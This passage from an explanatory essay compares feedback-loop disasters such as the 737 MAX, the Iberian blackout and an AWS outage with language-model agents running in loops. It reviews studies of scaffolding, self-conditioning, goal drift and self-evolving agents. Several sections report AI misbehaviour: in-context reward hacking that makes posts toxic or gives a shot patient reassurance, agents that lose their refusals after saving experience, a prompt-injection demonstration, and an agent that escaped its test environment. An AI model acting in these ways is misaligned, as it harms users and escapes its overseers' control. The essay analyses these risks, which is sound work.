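degrees from where it started. If *a* is 2.5 and *c* is 2, it has moved 2.5 degrees after five rounds and 5 degrees after ten. The cockpit indicator runs from 0, the nose-down limit, to about 17, and each unit is one degree. An aircraft that starts at 5 units therefore reaches the limit after ten rounds, or after just two if the pilots only touch the switches briefly in between. The controller of the furnace described earlier had a limit on the position of its valve as well as on each move. Boeing limited each activation of MCAS but not their sum, so only the end of the stabiliser's travel limited the total.

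Pilots can also hold the nose up by pulling the control column, but the further the stabiliser moves, the harder they must pull. Certification rules allow at most 75 pounds of force, for short periods with both hands. On flight 610 the recorder showed 103 pounds, and the crew could no longer hold altitude. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back also interrupted any automatic nose-down movement. Boeing disabled this feature while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work while pilots were pulling.

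### How Boeing assessed repetition

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake and classified this as a "major" hazard. That category is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and covers failures that make an aircraft harder to control or increase the crew's workload. KNKT reports that Boeing's engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated activation and judged it no worse than a single activation, because they assumed the pilots would trim out each movement.

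In terms of the formula, they assumed that *c* equals *a*, which makes the total zero after any number of rounds. The reasoning was valid, but it depended entirely on the pilots making a full correction every time. If the pilots fall short by half a degree each time, the total grows with every round.

Boeing also followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond to such a failure within three seconds. The captain of flight 610 pulled the column back in under two seconds, but he did not use the trim switches until the movement had gone on for ten seconds, and on the second activation he took eight. One reason is that he was also dealing with other effects of the sensor fault, which made the column shake to warn of a stall and produced warnings about speed and altitude. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, by the US accident investigators, the NTSB, found that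 Boeing's simulator tests had moved the stabiliser directly, without simulating a sensor fault, so the test pilots did not face these other warnings.

KNKT says that the simulator tests covered a movement of 0.6 degrees, the limit at high speed, but never the full 2.5 degrees. According to the NTSB, Boeing said that pilots evaluated the function again in the simulator after the company extended it to low speeds in 2016, and that the hazard class didn't change. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but in both of them nobody tested the sensor fault itself. Because the class was only "major", the rules didn't require Boeing to trace how single faults could lead to the hazard. KNKT argues that such an analysis could have identified the dependence on one sensor. That might have shown that the classification was too optimistic.

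The crew on the previous Lion Air flight had dealt with the same fault on the same aircraft. It took them three minutes and 40 seconds to understand what was happening, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit. The captain then used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric motor from the stabiliser. When he switched the motor back on, the nose went down again, so he disconnected it and left it off. They flew on to Jakarta, adjusting the stabiliser by hand. The captain reported the warnings about speed and altitude but not the runaway stabiliser or his use of the cutout switches, so the mechanics looked for the wrong fault. On the next morning's flight, the automatic system pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The new crew fully countered nearly all of these movements but only partly countered the last few, and all 189 people on board died.

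After that crash the US regulator instructed pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. On 10 March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used them after MCAS activated a second time. By then the stabiliser was too far nose down, and cutting the power didn't bring it back. The flight recorder data suggests that someone restored the power about half a minute before the crash. The pilots made two brief corrections, and five seconds later MCAS moved the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* counts four MCAS activations in the six-minute flight.

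On all three flights, a single wrong reading triggered the loop. The pilots' corrections were part of the loop, because the system activated again five seconds after a correction. The cutout switches broke the loop but could not undo the movement that had already built up. They worked on the flight where the crew brought the aircraft close to balance before using them.

### Generators that disconnect to protect themselves

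At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. According to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, it was Europe's worst blackout in more than 20 years and the first in mainland Europe to involve a cascade of rising voltage. A panel of 49 experts published its final report in March 2026.

The cascade depended on reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without doing any work. A surplus raises the voltage, and lines that carry little power add to the surplus. Grid operators therefore need equipment that absorbs reactive power. Many power stations do this while they run, and operators can also connect shunt reactors, large coils built for the purpose.

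A generator disconnects itself if the voltage gets too high, because high voltage can damage it. That is sensible for the generator, but it also stops absorbing reactive power, which raises the voltage for the others. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel's briefing on its findings, gives the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts (MW) of generation disconnect near Granada after a transformer trips |
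| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

These are only the largest losses. According to a chapter of the final report, reproduced in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), the successive trips removed more than 3,000 MW of generation. Small solar installations, including some on house roofs, also disconnected, so their owners drew power from the grid instead. This reduced the flow on some lines, which raised the voltage further.

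A simplified example shows when such a cascade stops. Suppose one generator disconnects at 436 kilovolts, the next at 437, another at 438 and so on, and the voltage reaches 436. If each disconnection raises the voltage by half a kilovolt, the first takes it to 436.5 and the cascade stops. If each adds 1.5 kilovolts, the first takes it to 437.5, which disconnects the second, and the cascade continues until no generators are left. As with the agents that fix bugs, the outcome depends on whether each event causes more or less than one other. For generators, this depends on how close together their limits are and how much reactive power the rest of the grid can absorb. An engineer can't learn either of these things by inspecting one generator.

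Spain's main power lines normally run at 400 kilovolts, and the rules allowed up to 435 on occasion, compared with 420 in Portugal. This left little margin before generators began to disconnect. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so when they produced less they absorbed less. Some conventional power stations absorbed less than the rules required and faced no financial penalty.

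Earlier corrections had also used up some of the margin. Power flows on the European grid had begun to oscillate that morning. The Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations with an agreed procedure, but this reduced the load on the lines and so raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. Operators had also disconnected shunt reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations, and by 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use.

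The blackout supports the view that protective actions which make sense separately can bring down the whole system. It is an imperfect example, because the panel found that many generators' protection settings broke the rules or didn't suit the grid's needs. Correct settings might have slowed or stopped the cascade. But full compliance would still have left some of the weakness in place, because the fixed proportion at the wind and solar plants was a normal way of operating, and the requirements for conventional stations didn't specify how quickly they must respond.

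The loss near Granada is the nearest thing to a single trigger, although ENTSO-E (2026) attributes the blackout to many interacting factors. Only 24 seconds passed between that loss and the separation from France and Morocco, and the two larger losses came in the last five. The remaining shunt reactors could have absorbed reactive power, but there was no time to switch them on by hand. The automatic defences were fast enough, but they disconnected customers, which is the right response to too little generation. Disconnecting customers couldn't correct the excess voltage, because equipment that is cut off no longer absorbs reactive power.

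Since every generator had stopped, operators had to rebuild the grid piece by piece. *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025), from the EU energy regulator ACER, credits the recovery to hydroelectric plants and the links with France and Morocco. The work took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

### An empty address record

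Six months later, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, followed almost the opposite course. The first failure was over in moments, but the recovery took most of a day and caused more failures. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* is the company's own account, so outsiders can't check it in detail, but it is unusually specific.

DynamoDB is a database that many of Amazon's other services use. To reach it, a program looks up its name in DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. Amazon constantly changes DynamoDB's DNS entries as machines join or leave service. A program called the Planner periodically writes a new list of addresses, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the lists. The copies run independently in different places so that one can fail without stopping the updates.

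On the night of 19 October 2025, two of the Enactors interfered with each other in Amazon's data centres in Northern Virginia:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, which was true, and began to apply it. Unusual delays slowed it down.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans.
3. The second Enactor took one of the newest, applied it quickly everywhere and started to delete plans that were now far out of date.
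4. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced the new plan with its old one.
5. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, and with it every address in the entry.

The first Enactor made its check only once, at the start, and the result was no longer correct by the time it mattered, much like the thermostat reading that arrives one step late. The clean-up correctly identified the plan as old, but the plan was still in use. The software fault, which AWS calls a latent defect, appears only when two copies run with particular timing, so tests of a single Enactor would not have revealed it. The extra copies were a safety measure, but they made the race possible, the kind of side effect Perrow expected from backup parts.

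From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs that looked up DynamoDB found no address. The automation couldn't repair the entry because no Enactor could apply a new plan after the active one was deleted. Engineers had identified the problem by 12:38 a.m. and manually restored the addresses by 2:25.

### A recovery that overloaded itself

The outage lasted more than fourteen hours, but the empty record alone would have caused only about three. While DynamoDB was unreachable, a program that manages Amazon's physical servers was losing contact with them. The program holds a temporary claim, called a lease, on each server and needs DynamoDB to keep renewing it. Without a lease, a server can't accept new virtual machines, which are the computers customers rent. Virtual machines already running were unaffected.

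At 2:25 the program began to renew all the expired leases at once. There were so many that attempts timed out before it could finish them, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. For example, if 10,000 servers need leases and the program can process 100 attempts a minute with a five-minute time limit, the first 500 attempts succeed and the other 9,500 expire. New attempts join the queue behind them. If the program still processes the expired attempts, the new ones also expire before it reaches them, so it stays fully busy without renewing any leases. AWS calls this state congestive collapse. It began when DynamoDB came back and continued because of the retries.

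Amazon had no established procedure for this situation. Engineers tried several other fixes, then at 4:14 limited the incoming work and restarted selected machines, which emptied their queues. In the example, admitting 400 servers at a time would let every attempt finish within four minutes, and all 10,000 servers would be back in 100 minutes. Amazon's engineers took 74 minutes to bring back the actual number of servers.

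New virtual machines could now start, but the system that connects them to the network also had a backlog. The load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, use an automatic health check that removes a machine from service if it doesn't respond and returns it when it does. Many new machines were healthy but not yet connected, so they failed one check and passed another. Repeatedly removing and returning them overloaded the checking system, which delayed the checks. The delays triggered an automatic failover that took whole groups of machines out of service, including healthy ones. Like the Spanish generators, the health checks followed a rule that works for one faulty unit but does harm when it removes many at once.

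Monitoring detected this at 6:52, and at 9:36 engineers switched off the automatic failover, which brought all the healthy capacity back. Disabling this protection was the correct repair because its readings had become unreliable. A smaller incident that night had a similar cause. Amazon had designed its customer support site to bypass an account system if that system failed to respond. The system instead returned invalid answers, so the bypass never started and the site locked out legitimate users. As at Buncefield, the safeguard covered one kind of failure but not a misleading signal.

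Engineers had far more time to intervene in the AWS outage than operators had in Spain, where the grid collapsed within half a minute. They fixed the address record by hand, slowed the flow of work, cleared the queues and disconnected a protective mechanism, and they removed the last limits only in the afternoon. The outage lasted more than fourteen hours, nearly twelve of them after they had repaired the original fault. AWS has since disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it fixes the race condition. It is also adding a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks, and a control that slows incoming work as a queue grows. AWS already tested its server management system at large scale, and it is now building tests of how that system recovers.

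## How far the older failures apply to language-model agents

None of the six older failures involved a language model, and they differ from one another more than a list of disasters might suggest.

| Case | Did every part work as specified? | What did the automation lack? | Did repetition multiply the harm? | Did it outrun people? | What ended it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | Probably, apart from late trade reports | The price | Probably, through resales | Yes, within minutes | Perhaps a five-second pause |
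| Knight Capital | No, one server ran old code | A count of shares already traded | Yes, and a repair spread the fault | Partly; staff had 45 minutes but no clear procedure | Knight stopped sending orders |
| Buncefield | No, a gauge stuck and a switch was disabled | The real fuel level | No | No, staff had almost three hours | Nothing before the explosion |
| 737 MAX | No, a sensor was wrong | The true angle and a record of its own movements | Yes | On two of three flights | Cutout switches, on one flight |
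| Iberian blackout | No, many settings broke the rules | The voltage, at many wind and solar plants | Yes | Yes, in 24 seconds | Nothing; every generator stopped |
| AWS outage | No, the software had a latent fault | Whether the old plan was in use | Yes, through retries | No, but repairs took most of a day | Engineers, step by step |

Of the six accidents, only the Flash Crash comes close to being one in which every part worked, and even there traders received late data. In the other five, something was broken, badly set up or defective. Missing information is the most common feature across all six, although in hindsight it is easy to find missing information in almost any accident.

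The six cases therefore give only modest support to the claim that sound parts can form an unsafe loop, and stronger support to the claim that a loop can turn a small fault into a disaster. The 737 MAX's bad sensor reading would probably have been manageable if MCAS had moved the stabiliser only once. This matters for language models because nobody expects them to be free of faults. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, that models are prone to making up answers and losing track of a task in long contexts.

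### Cases chosen because they ended badly

Six disasters can't show how often automated loops fail, because people write accident reports only about loops that went wrong. Thermostats, autopilots and the industrial controllers that Reynolds described run every day without anyone investigating them. Someone who read only about plane crashes would likewise badly overestimate the danger of flying.

They can show that a mechanism exists, and for that a single case is enough. Chiodo and Müller (2025), in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, describe a clean one from 2011, when two booksellers on Amazon let programs set the price of the same book about flies. One program charged 0.9963 times the other's price, to be slightly cheaper. The other charged 1.270589 times the first one's price. Each daily round therefore multiplied the price by

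0.9963 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.266

At that rate, a $100 book would cost more than $20 million after 52 days, and the real price reached $23,698,655.93. Both programs followed their rules exactly. The loop ended when one seller switched off its program.

Engineers of large computer systems have studied a similar mechanism more formally. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) trace some outages to "sins of composition", cycles in which parts that would each stabilize alone keep disturbing one another. In one of their simulations, a server can handle 35 requests per step, and clients send 30 and resend any request that goes unanswered for four steps. The system recovers from a small surge in demand, but after a larger one, the retries keep the server overloaded even when demand has returned to 30.

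Both runs have the same parts and normal load. Months of smooth operation would show only that no surge had yet been large enough to cause the failure, so a long harmless record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The simulation is also encouraging, because serving original requests before retries can eliminate the failure without changing the server's capacity.

In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched hundreds of public incident reports for outages that continued after their original cause had gone. They found 21, including at least four of the 15 major AWS outages in a decade. The AWS figure is a share of major outages, and it can't show how often loops fail because nobody publishes reports on loops that ran well. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) calls metastable failures rare overall but surprisingly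 common among widely reported cloud outages.

Stock markets come closest to providing a rate, because researchers can count sudden price moves on every trading day. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, looked for moves of more than 0.8% in one direction within 1.5 seconds, over more than ten trades. They found 526 in 100 heavily traded American shares in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. On average, each share had one about every 48 trading days in 2014 and every 17 in 2021.

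The figure depends heavily on the definition. In *How do participants behave during Flash events?* (2018), Aquilina, Eyles and colleagues at the UK's financial regulator counted only price moves of at least 1% that reversed by half or more within 30 minutes, affected at least two trading venues and were not prompted by news. They also excluded moves that set off a circuit breaker. They found 40 such events in about 350 British shares over 18 months, or one per share every 13 years on average.

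Averages also hide clusters of events. Henrichs and colleagues counted 492 events that occurred on one day in January 2021, 444 of them in American Airlines shares. An agent tested only on ordinary days could look much safer than it is.

Sudden price moves don't always come from feedback loops. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) proposed that very fast moves mark a shift to an "all-machine phase" of trading, in which people have no time to act. Henrichs and colleagues found that these moves mostly happen when few orders are waiting, and they think this is a likelier cause than traders' programs reacting to one another. In the British data, high-frequency traders at first traded against the move and only later made it worse. The FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* estimates that a loop between the currency market and the market in related contracts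 made the currency market's shortage of willing traders 12% worse, which is a real effect but far from a runaway one.

Selection also works in the other direction, because some loops do harm that nobody investigates as an accident. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that began to set prices by algorithm. Where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose by roughly 36% and drivers paid more, although the programs had no way to communicate.

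Engineers tuned each of the harmless loops for a known process and gave it a short list of possible actions, an advantage that many agents lack. Whether an agent runs safely like a thermostat or fails like the systems in the disasters depends on how a language model differs from the components of both.

### What a language model can do that a valve cannot

Some differences make agents safer. The older devices had fixed inputs, so MCAS could not consult the aircraft's other sensor. An agent with a command line can look for information that its prompt left out. An agent monitoring the Buncefield tank, for example, could compare the unchanging level reading with the flow in the pipeline. A missing variable was the most consistent feature of the six cases, but it is therefore a weaker precedent for agents. The agent still needs access to the second reading and has to make the comparison.

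A language model also brings general knowledge to its task. The booksellers' programs couldn't recognize that $23 million was an absurd price for a book, whereas a model would very probably flag it if its prompt allowed it to object. Models can ask for help too. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that on complex tasks the agent pauses to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. But asking about an unclear request is easier than detecting that a whole run has gone wrong, and a question helps only if someone answers it. Employees at Knight generally left the warning emails unread.

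Agents are also harder to secure because nobody can list every command they might run, whereas MCAS could affect the aircraft only by moving the stabiliser. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* gives the example of an agent that is asked to organise files and might also delete what it takes to be duplicates and move the rest into new folders. A hazard analysis that starts from a list of commands, as STPA does, has to group an agent's commands by effect, for example by treating all those that delete data as one group.

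An agent can change what its loop connects to. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security firm Zenity Labs in which hidden instructions in an agent's input made it set up a new chat connection. The agent then accepted messages from the attacker's program. None of the older devices could add its own inputs, so a diagram of its loop stayed accurate until a person changed the wiring.

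An agent can also respond differently to the same situation, unlike a thermostat, because small changes in the wording of a prompt can alter a model's output. A tester therefore cannot measure an agent's gain once and treat it as fixed. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce a failure if they word the task slightly differently.

The most important difference for stopping an agent is that it may find another way to act when something blocks it. Once the pilots had cut the power to the stabiliser motor, MCAS had no other way to push the nose down. Power Peg could not switch to another broker when Knight stopped sending orders. These stops worked partly because each system had only one way to act. An agent may have many, so a limit that would reliably stop a trading program may only redirect the agent. OpenAI's agent, for example, escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

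### How researchers use the comparison

Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use the Flash Crash as an example of a feedback loop among many agents. Their main point is about speed, and they expect more instability as more fast-moving agents interact. They note that later research found that high-frequency traders' programs contributed to the crash but did not start it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) adapts their account and suggests that AI agents might even trigger such instability strategically. The Flash Crash is not a precedent for that, because the fund company's program only followed a rule about volume.

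Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* opens with a fictional disaster in 2028. A cloud company fails, and its customers' agents start servers at its competitors. The competitors' agents mistake the rush for an attack and lock out new customers. Companies switch to their own machines, demand for electricity jumps, and the power companies' agents impose blackouts. The article compares this to a flash crash in which each agent does "exactly what it's meant to". The story illustrates tight coupling well, but five of the six real cases also needed a defect, so failures in which every agent works as intended may be less common.

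Chiodo and Müller think the main danger is that developers don't know which other programs theirs will meet. They call for public registers of important systems, licences for developers and automatic shut-offs. The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems, so halving the number of untracked systems would remove about three quarters of the unknown pairings. Shut-off thresholds are hard to choose. Knight traded so much that the limit they propose for it, $1 million of trades a minute, would have stopped it on any ordinary day.

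Reid and colleagues conclude more narrowly that crashes of this kind are familiar, and that what is new is that fast loops could spread beyond high-frequency trading. For example, if shopping agents all switched to the cheapest insurer at once, they could push its price up and then all leave again.

### Four predictions

Testers can run the same agent a thousand times in a copy of its environment, which nobody could do with the Spanish grid. If the older failures are a good guide, four things should show up in such tests, none of which requires the model to have goals.

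**Single-prompt tests will probably mispredict behaviour in a loop.** The Flash Crash program and Amazon's Enactors would both have passed if tested in isolation. To check this for language models, researchers could score several models on single prompts and then run them in the same scaffold. To confirm the prediction, the failures in the loop would have to differ from what the single-prompt scores imply. A lower success rate on long tasks would not be enough, because even independent errors accumulate over many steps. If the scores correctly predicted the models' failure rates and ranking, single-prompt tests would be sufficient for that kind of loop.

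**Errors should lead to more errors.** Each MCAS movement added to the earlier ones, and Amazon's timeouts caused more timeouts. Reid and colleagues expect early errors to compound in long plans that nobody can check along the way. A direct test would run an agent from two versions of the same context, one with an earlier mistake and one with that mistake corrected, and count the new mistakes after each. Equal counts would mean that errors add up but don't compound. If the model made fewer new mistakes after seeing the old one, the loop would be correcting itself and the prediction would be wrong.

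**Identical copies of a model should tend to fail together.** At Knight, the fault spread when a repair made the seven good servers like the bad one. Suppose two models check the same code and each misses 5% of the faults. Both overlook one fault in 400 if their misses are independent, but one in 20 if they miss the same faults, in which case the second check adds nothing. Researchers could test the prediction by comparing how often pairs of identical models and pairs from different developers overlook the same faults. Hammond and colleagues warn that developers' training data overlaps heavily, so even different models may share weaknesses. The prediction is wrong if identical copies overlook the same faults no more often than chance.

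**Agents are likely to cause harm faster than people can stop it.** If ten agents each act every ten seconds and a person needs 30 seconds to review an action, checking every action takes 30 full-time reviewers. But having enough time doesn't guarantee that people will step in. The staff at Buncefield had hours to stop the flow of petrol and didn't. The useful measurement compares how long an agent's first harmful action takes to become irreversible with how long a person needs to notice it, decide what to do and stop the harm. The prediction should fail where people can reverse most of what an agent does. Digital Watch reports that most agent actions in Anthropic's data are reversible, with rare exceptions such as messages to outsiders.

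## What happens when one language model runs in a loop

Researchers have tested the first two of these predictions on single agents. Single-prompt safety scores held up in some scaffolds but not others, and errors led to more errors only in some models.

### Six models in three scaffolds

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six leading models the same 2,617 test questions, both as single prompts and through three scaffolds. The questions cover social bias, common misconceptions, when to refuse a request, and sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Gringras analysed 60,112 scored answers. With single prompts, 75.9% of the answers were safe.

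| Scaffold | How it works | Change in safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | The model alternates between reasoning and using tools, for up to five cycles | −0.8 points |
| Critic | A second copy of the model reviews the answer, and the first may revise it once | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question, separate calls answer the parts, and a last call combines them | −7.3 points |

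Gringras decided before collecting the data to treat a difference within two points as no practical difference. ReAct and the critic met that standard, which somewhat supports the view that safety carries over.

Accuracy on some bias questions changed more than the averages show, however. Some of these questions come with a passage that contains the answer, while for others the right answer is that nobody can tell. The critic reduced accuracy on the answerable questions from 84.9% to 67.9% and slightly raised it on the rest. In another experiment, Gringras ran chains of four calls and varied only how insistently the prompts asked about bias. Mild prompts changed each model's score by less than four points. Insistent prompts lowered every model's score, by 2.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 22 for Mistral Large 2. Most of the loss was on answerable questions. The content of the scaffold's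 prompts therefore mattered more than the number of calls.

### Answer options that went missing

Much of the drop under map-reduce occurs because most of the questions are multiple choice and the calls that work on parts of a question rarely receive the answer options. Only the call that splits the question and the last call are given the full text. In 150 map-reduce runs recorded by Gringras, 75 of the original questions contained options, but only eight of the 423 calls that answered a part did. The last call receives the full question, but it also receives several answers from calls that never had the options.

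As a test, Gringras added the options to every call for 200 of the questions. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers to single prompts, 157 under map-reduce, and 186 under map-reduce with the options restored. The change recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss in four of the five models tested, but none of it in Llama 4. The added text also told the model to consider the options, so restoring them may not account for the whole recovery.

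Each call in these runs answered the question it received, but the scaffold had left out part of the question. Missing information was also the most common feature of the six older failures. Still, the drop in scores is partly due to the test format, since people who use agents seldom attach a list of possible answers to their requests. On most of the tests, switching from multiple choice to open-ended questions changed scores by about 5 to 20 points even when the question wasn't split.

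### Models that moved in opposite directions

Map-reduce barely changed the average sycophancy score, but it changed individual models' scores a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion in 49.0% of its answers to single prompts and 32.2% under map-reduce, while Llama 4's rate rose from 11.0% to 29.8%.

Gringras offers a tentative explanation. The questions describe the user, often including political views, and a model that splits a question sometimes copies those views into the parts. Opus did this on 50.4% of the questions and Llama 4 on 25.8%. Opus resisted giving in to the user on 18.7% of the questions where it copied the views, compared with 46.0% of the others. Llama 4 resisted on 12.4%, compared with 35.8%.

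This can't be the whole explanation. If Opus had copied the views as rarely as Llama 4, and had otherwise answered each kind of question as it did, it would have resisted on about 39% of the questions, still ten points below its score with single prompts. Llama 4 also started so low that it had little room to get worse.

These differences matter when choosing a model from its published scores. Of the five models given all four tests, Llama 4 had the lowest overall score on single prompts but the second highest under map-reduce, so single-prompt tests mispredicted which models would be safer in that scaffold.

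### Questions without consequences

None of these scaffolds acted on anything outside the conversation. The ReAct agent had a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching its own prompt, and it used a tool in only 24% of its runs. A wrong answer did not change files or send emails, so it had no consequences that could feed back to the model and lead to another mistake. The study shows how a scaffold can change a question, but it provides little evidence about closed loops. Gringras accepts that the small effect of ReAct may not hold for agents that retrieve external information.

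Pan and colleagues had warned about this limitation in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), arguing that tests on fixed questions miss the harm that comes from feedback. In one of their examples, an agent trying to increase engagement on Twitter rereads its earlier posts and makes the next ones more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. They named this in-context reward hacking, where the agent gets better at raising its score, with harmful side effects, although its weights never change.

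### Mistakes in the history

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied a loop in which a model receives its own earlier answers as input. They made the task as easy as they could, so it requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

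All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A model that was right 99% of the time at every turn would have a better than 50% chance of completing 68 turns without one.

The growing length of the context or the mistakes in it could explain this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues filled the conversation history with answers they wrote in the model's own format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

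With a fully correct history, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Larger models handled length better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. But accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely next text. After a series of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation, and larger models are better at continuing patterns.

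Reasoning before answering removed the effect. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons:

- Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete the task instead of continuing the text.
- The history no longer contained the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models may have worked on each new turn independently. Their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

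Other remedies worked less well. Models without this training still made more mistakes after a bad history, even when the prompt asked them to write out their steps. Asking them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem either, but removing the earlier turns from the context helped.

So, at least on sums, the prediction that errors lead to more errors holds for models that answer directly but not for models that reason first. Since the leading models now reason, self-conditioning may be a smaller problem than it was in 2025. But a programming agent can't ignore its earlier output as the Qwen3 models did, because its earlier edits are part of the code it is working on. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including online shopping and household tasks.

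### A wrong count that stays wrong

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off, in runs of 400 steps. The model kept a ledger. For each record it wrote a running count, added two numbers and flagged any code it had seen before. Serval scored these skills separately.

In 20 runs totaling 8,000 steps, the model never got the count wrong. Its risk of a first mistake with repeated codes rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second. Part of the increase occurred because codes can repeat from 150 or 300 steps earlier only late in a run.

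Serval then put irrelevant text before every record. This made the count wrong in all 20 runs, but the sums did not get clearly worse. A list of the codes already seen reduced mistakes with repeats, but the count was again wrong in every run. Adding notes to an agent's context to help with one part of a task may therefore disrupt another part.

In a separate experiment, Serval raised one count in the model's history by ten. In all 20 runs, the count was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. When each later message began with the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

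The error in the count stayed the same size. In the earlier calculation of errors and repairs, this is a repair rate of zero until something outside the model supplies the right value. Ordinary software can easily supply a count, but it's much harder for a scaffold to reliably indicate whether the agent's plan still makes sense.

### Drifting from a goal

An agent can also carry out each step correctly while moving away from its task. Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing objectives. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the context, which resembles self-conditioning. As Serval notes, the study measured drift over whole runs, so it doesn't show at which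 step an agent begins to drift.

Goal drift doesn't fit well with the picture of a looped model that pursues a single outcome past every obstacle, because an agent that drifts is poor at keeping a goal. Drift may make the agent less persistent, but it also means that an agent that starts a run with a harmless goal could end it with a harmful one.

### Agents that change themselves

Some agents also change between tasks by saving lessons from earlier work, writing tools for later use, or retraining their own model. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared such agents before and after these changes.

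One agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. It runs on a small model with 7 billion parameters and retrains itself on new tasks based on its recent failures. Retraining made it less safe in most of the risk categories that Shao and colleagues tested. The original agent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but after retraining it carried out such instructions and no longer avoided the websites.

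A loss of safety after retraining is perhaps unsurprising, because retraining changes the weights, but Shao and colleagues also found one in an agent whose weights stayed the same. This programming agent, built on a much larger Qwen3 model, spent three rounds on ordinary software problems and wrote down strategies that had worked. With these notes in its context, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, compared with 99.4% before. The share of requests that produced the harmful result rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. This result contradicts the argument that a model stays safe in a loop because its weights don't change.

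An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from its notes about what worked before. In one example, a medical agent had records in which reassuring the patient had worked well. When a user reported having been shot, the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. This is another case of in-context reward hacking, with saved records in place of old tweets. Shao and colleagues wrote the records for the 40 cases in their main test by hand, so the test shows what such records can do but doesn't measure how often agents produce them.

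Later studies found similar declines. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents on websites and in simulated households. Attacks succeeded more often after the agents had saved experience from earlier tasks, for every model and in every environment tested. This happened even when the earlier tasks were all harmless. Safety declined less in models that were safer to begin with, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

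*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) examines how agents carry unsafe skills from one session to the next. The study tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods, all with the same language model. All 21 saved unsafe skills, 19 loaded them in a later session, and 15 then used them to do harm. A skill can be unsafe because the agent saves everything it did in a successful run, including a step it should have left out.

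Part of the decline may reflect greater ability. In *SEABench* (2026), agents that had learned from experience had 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts, 33% more than the 833 for agents that had not. They also completed 32% more tasks, 340 out of 720 compared with 257. The two groups may therefore have had about the same number of safety failures per completed task. This comparison is rough because the failures and the completed tasks were counted over different sets of attempts. An owner who runs the agent for the same number of attempts would still get a third more failures.

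### Fifteen thousand attempts at a repair

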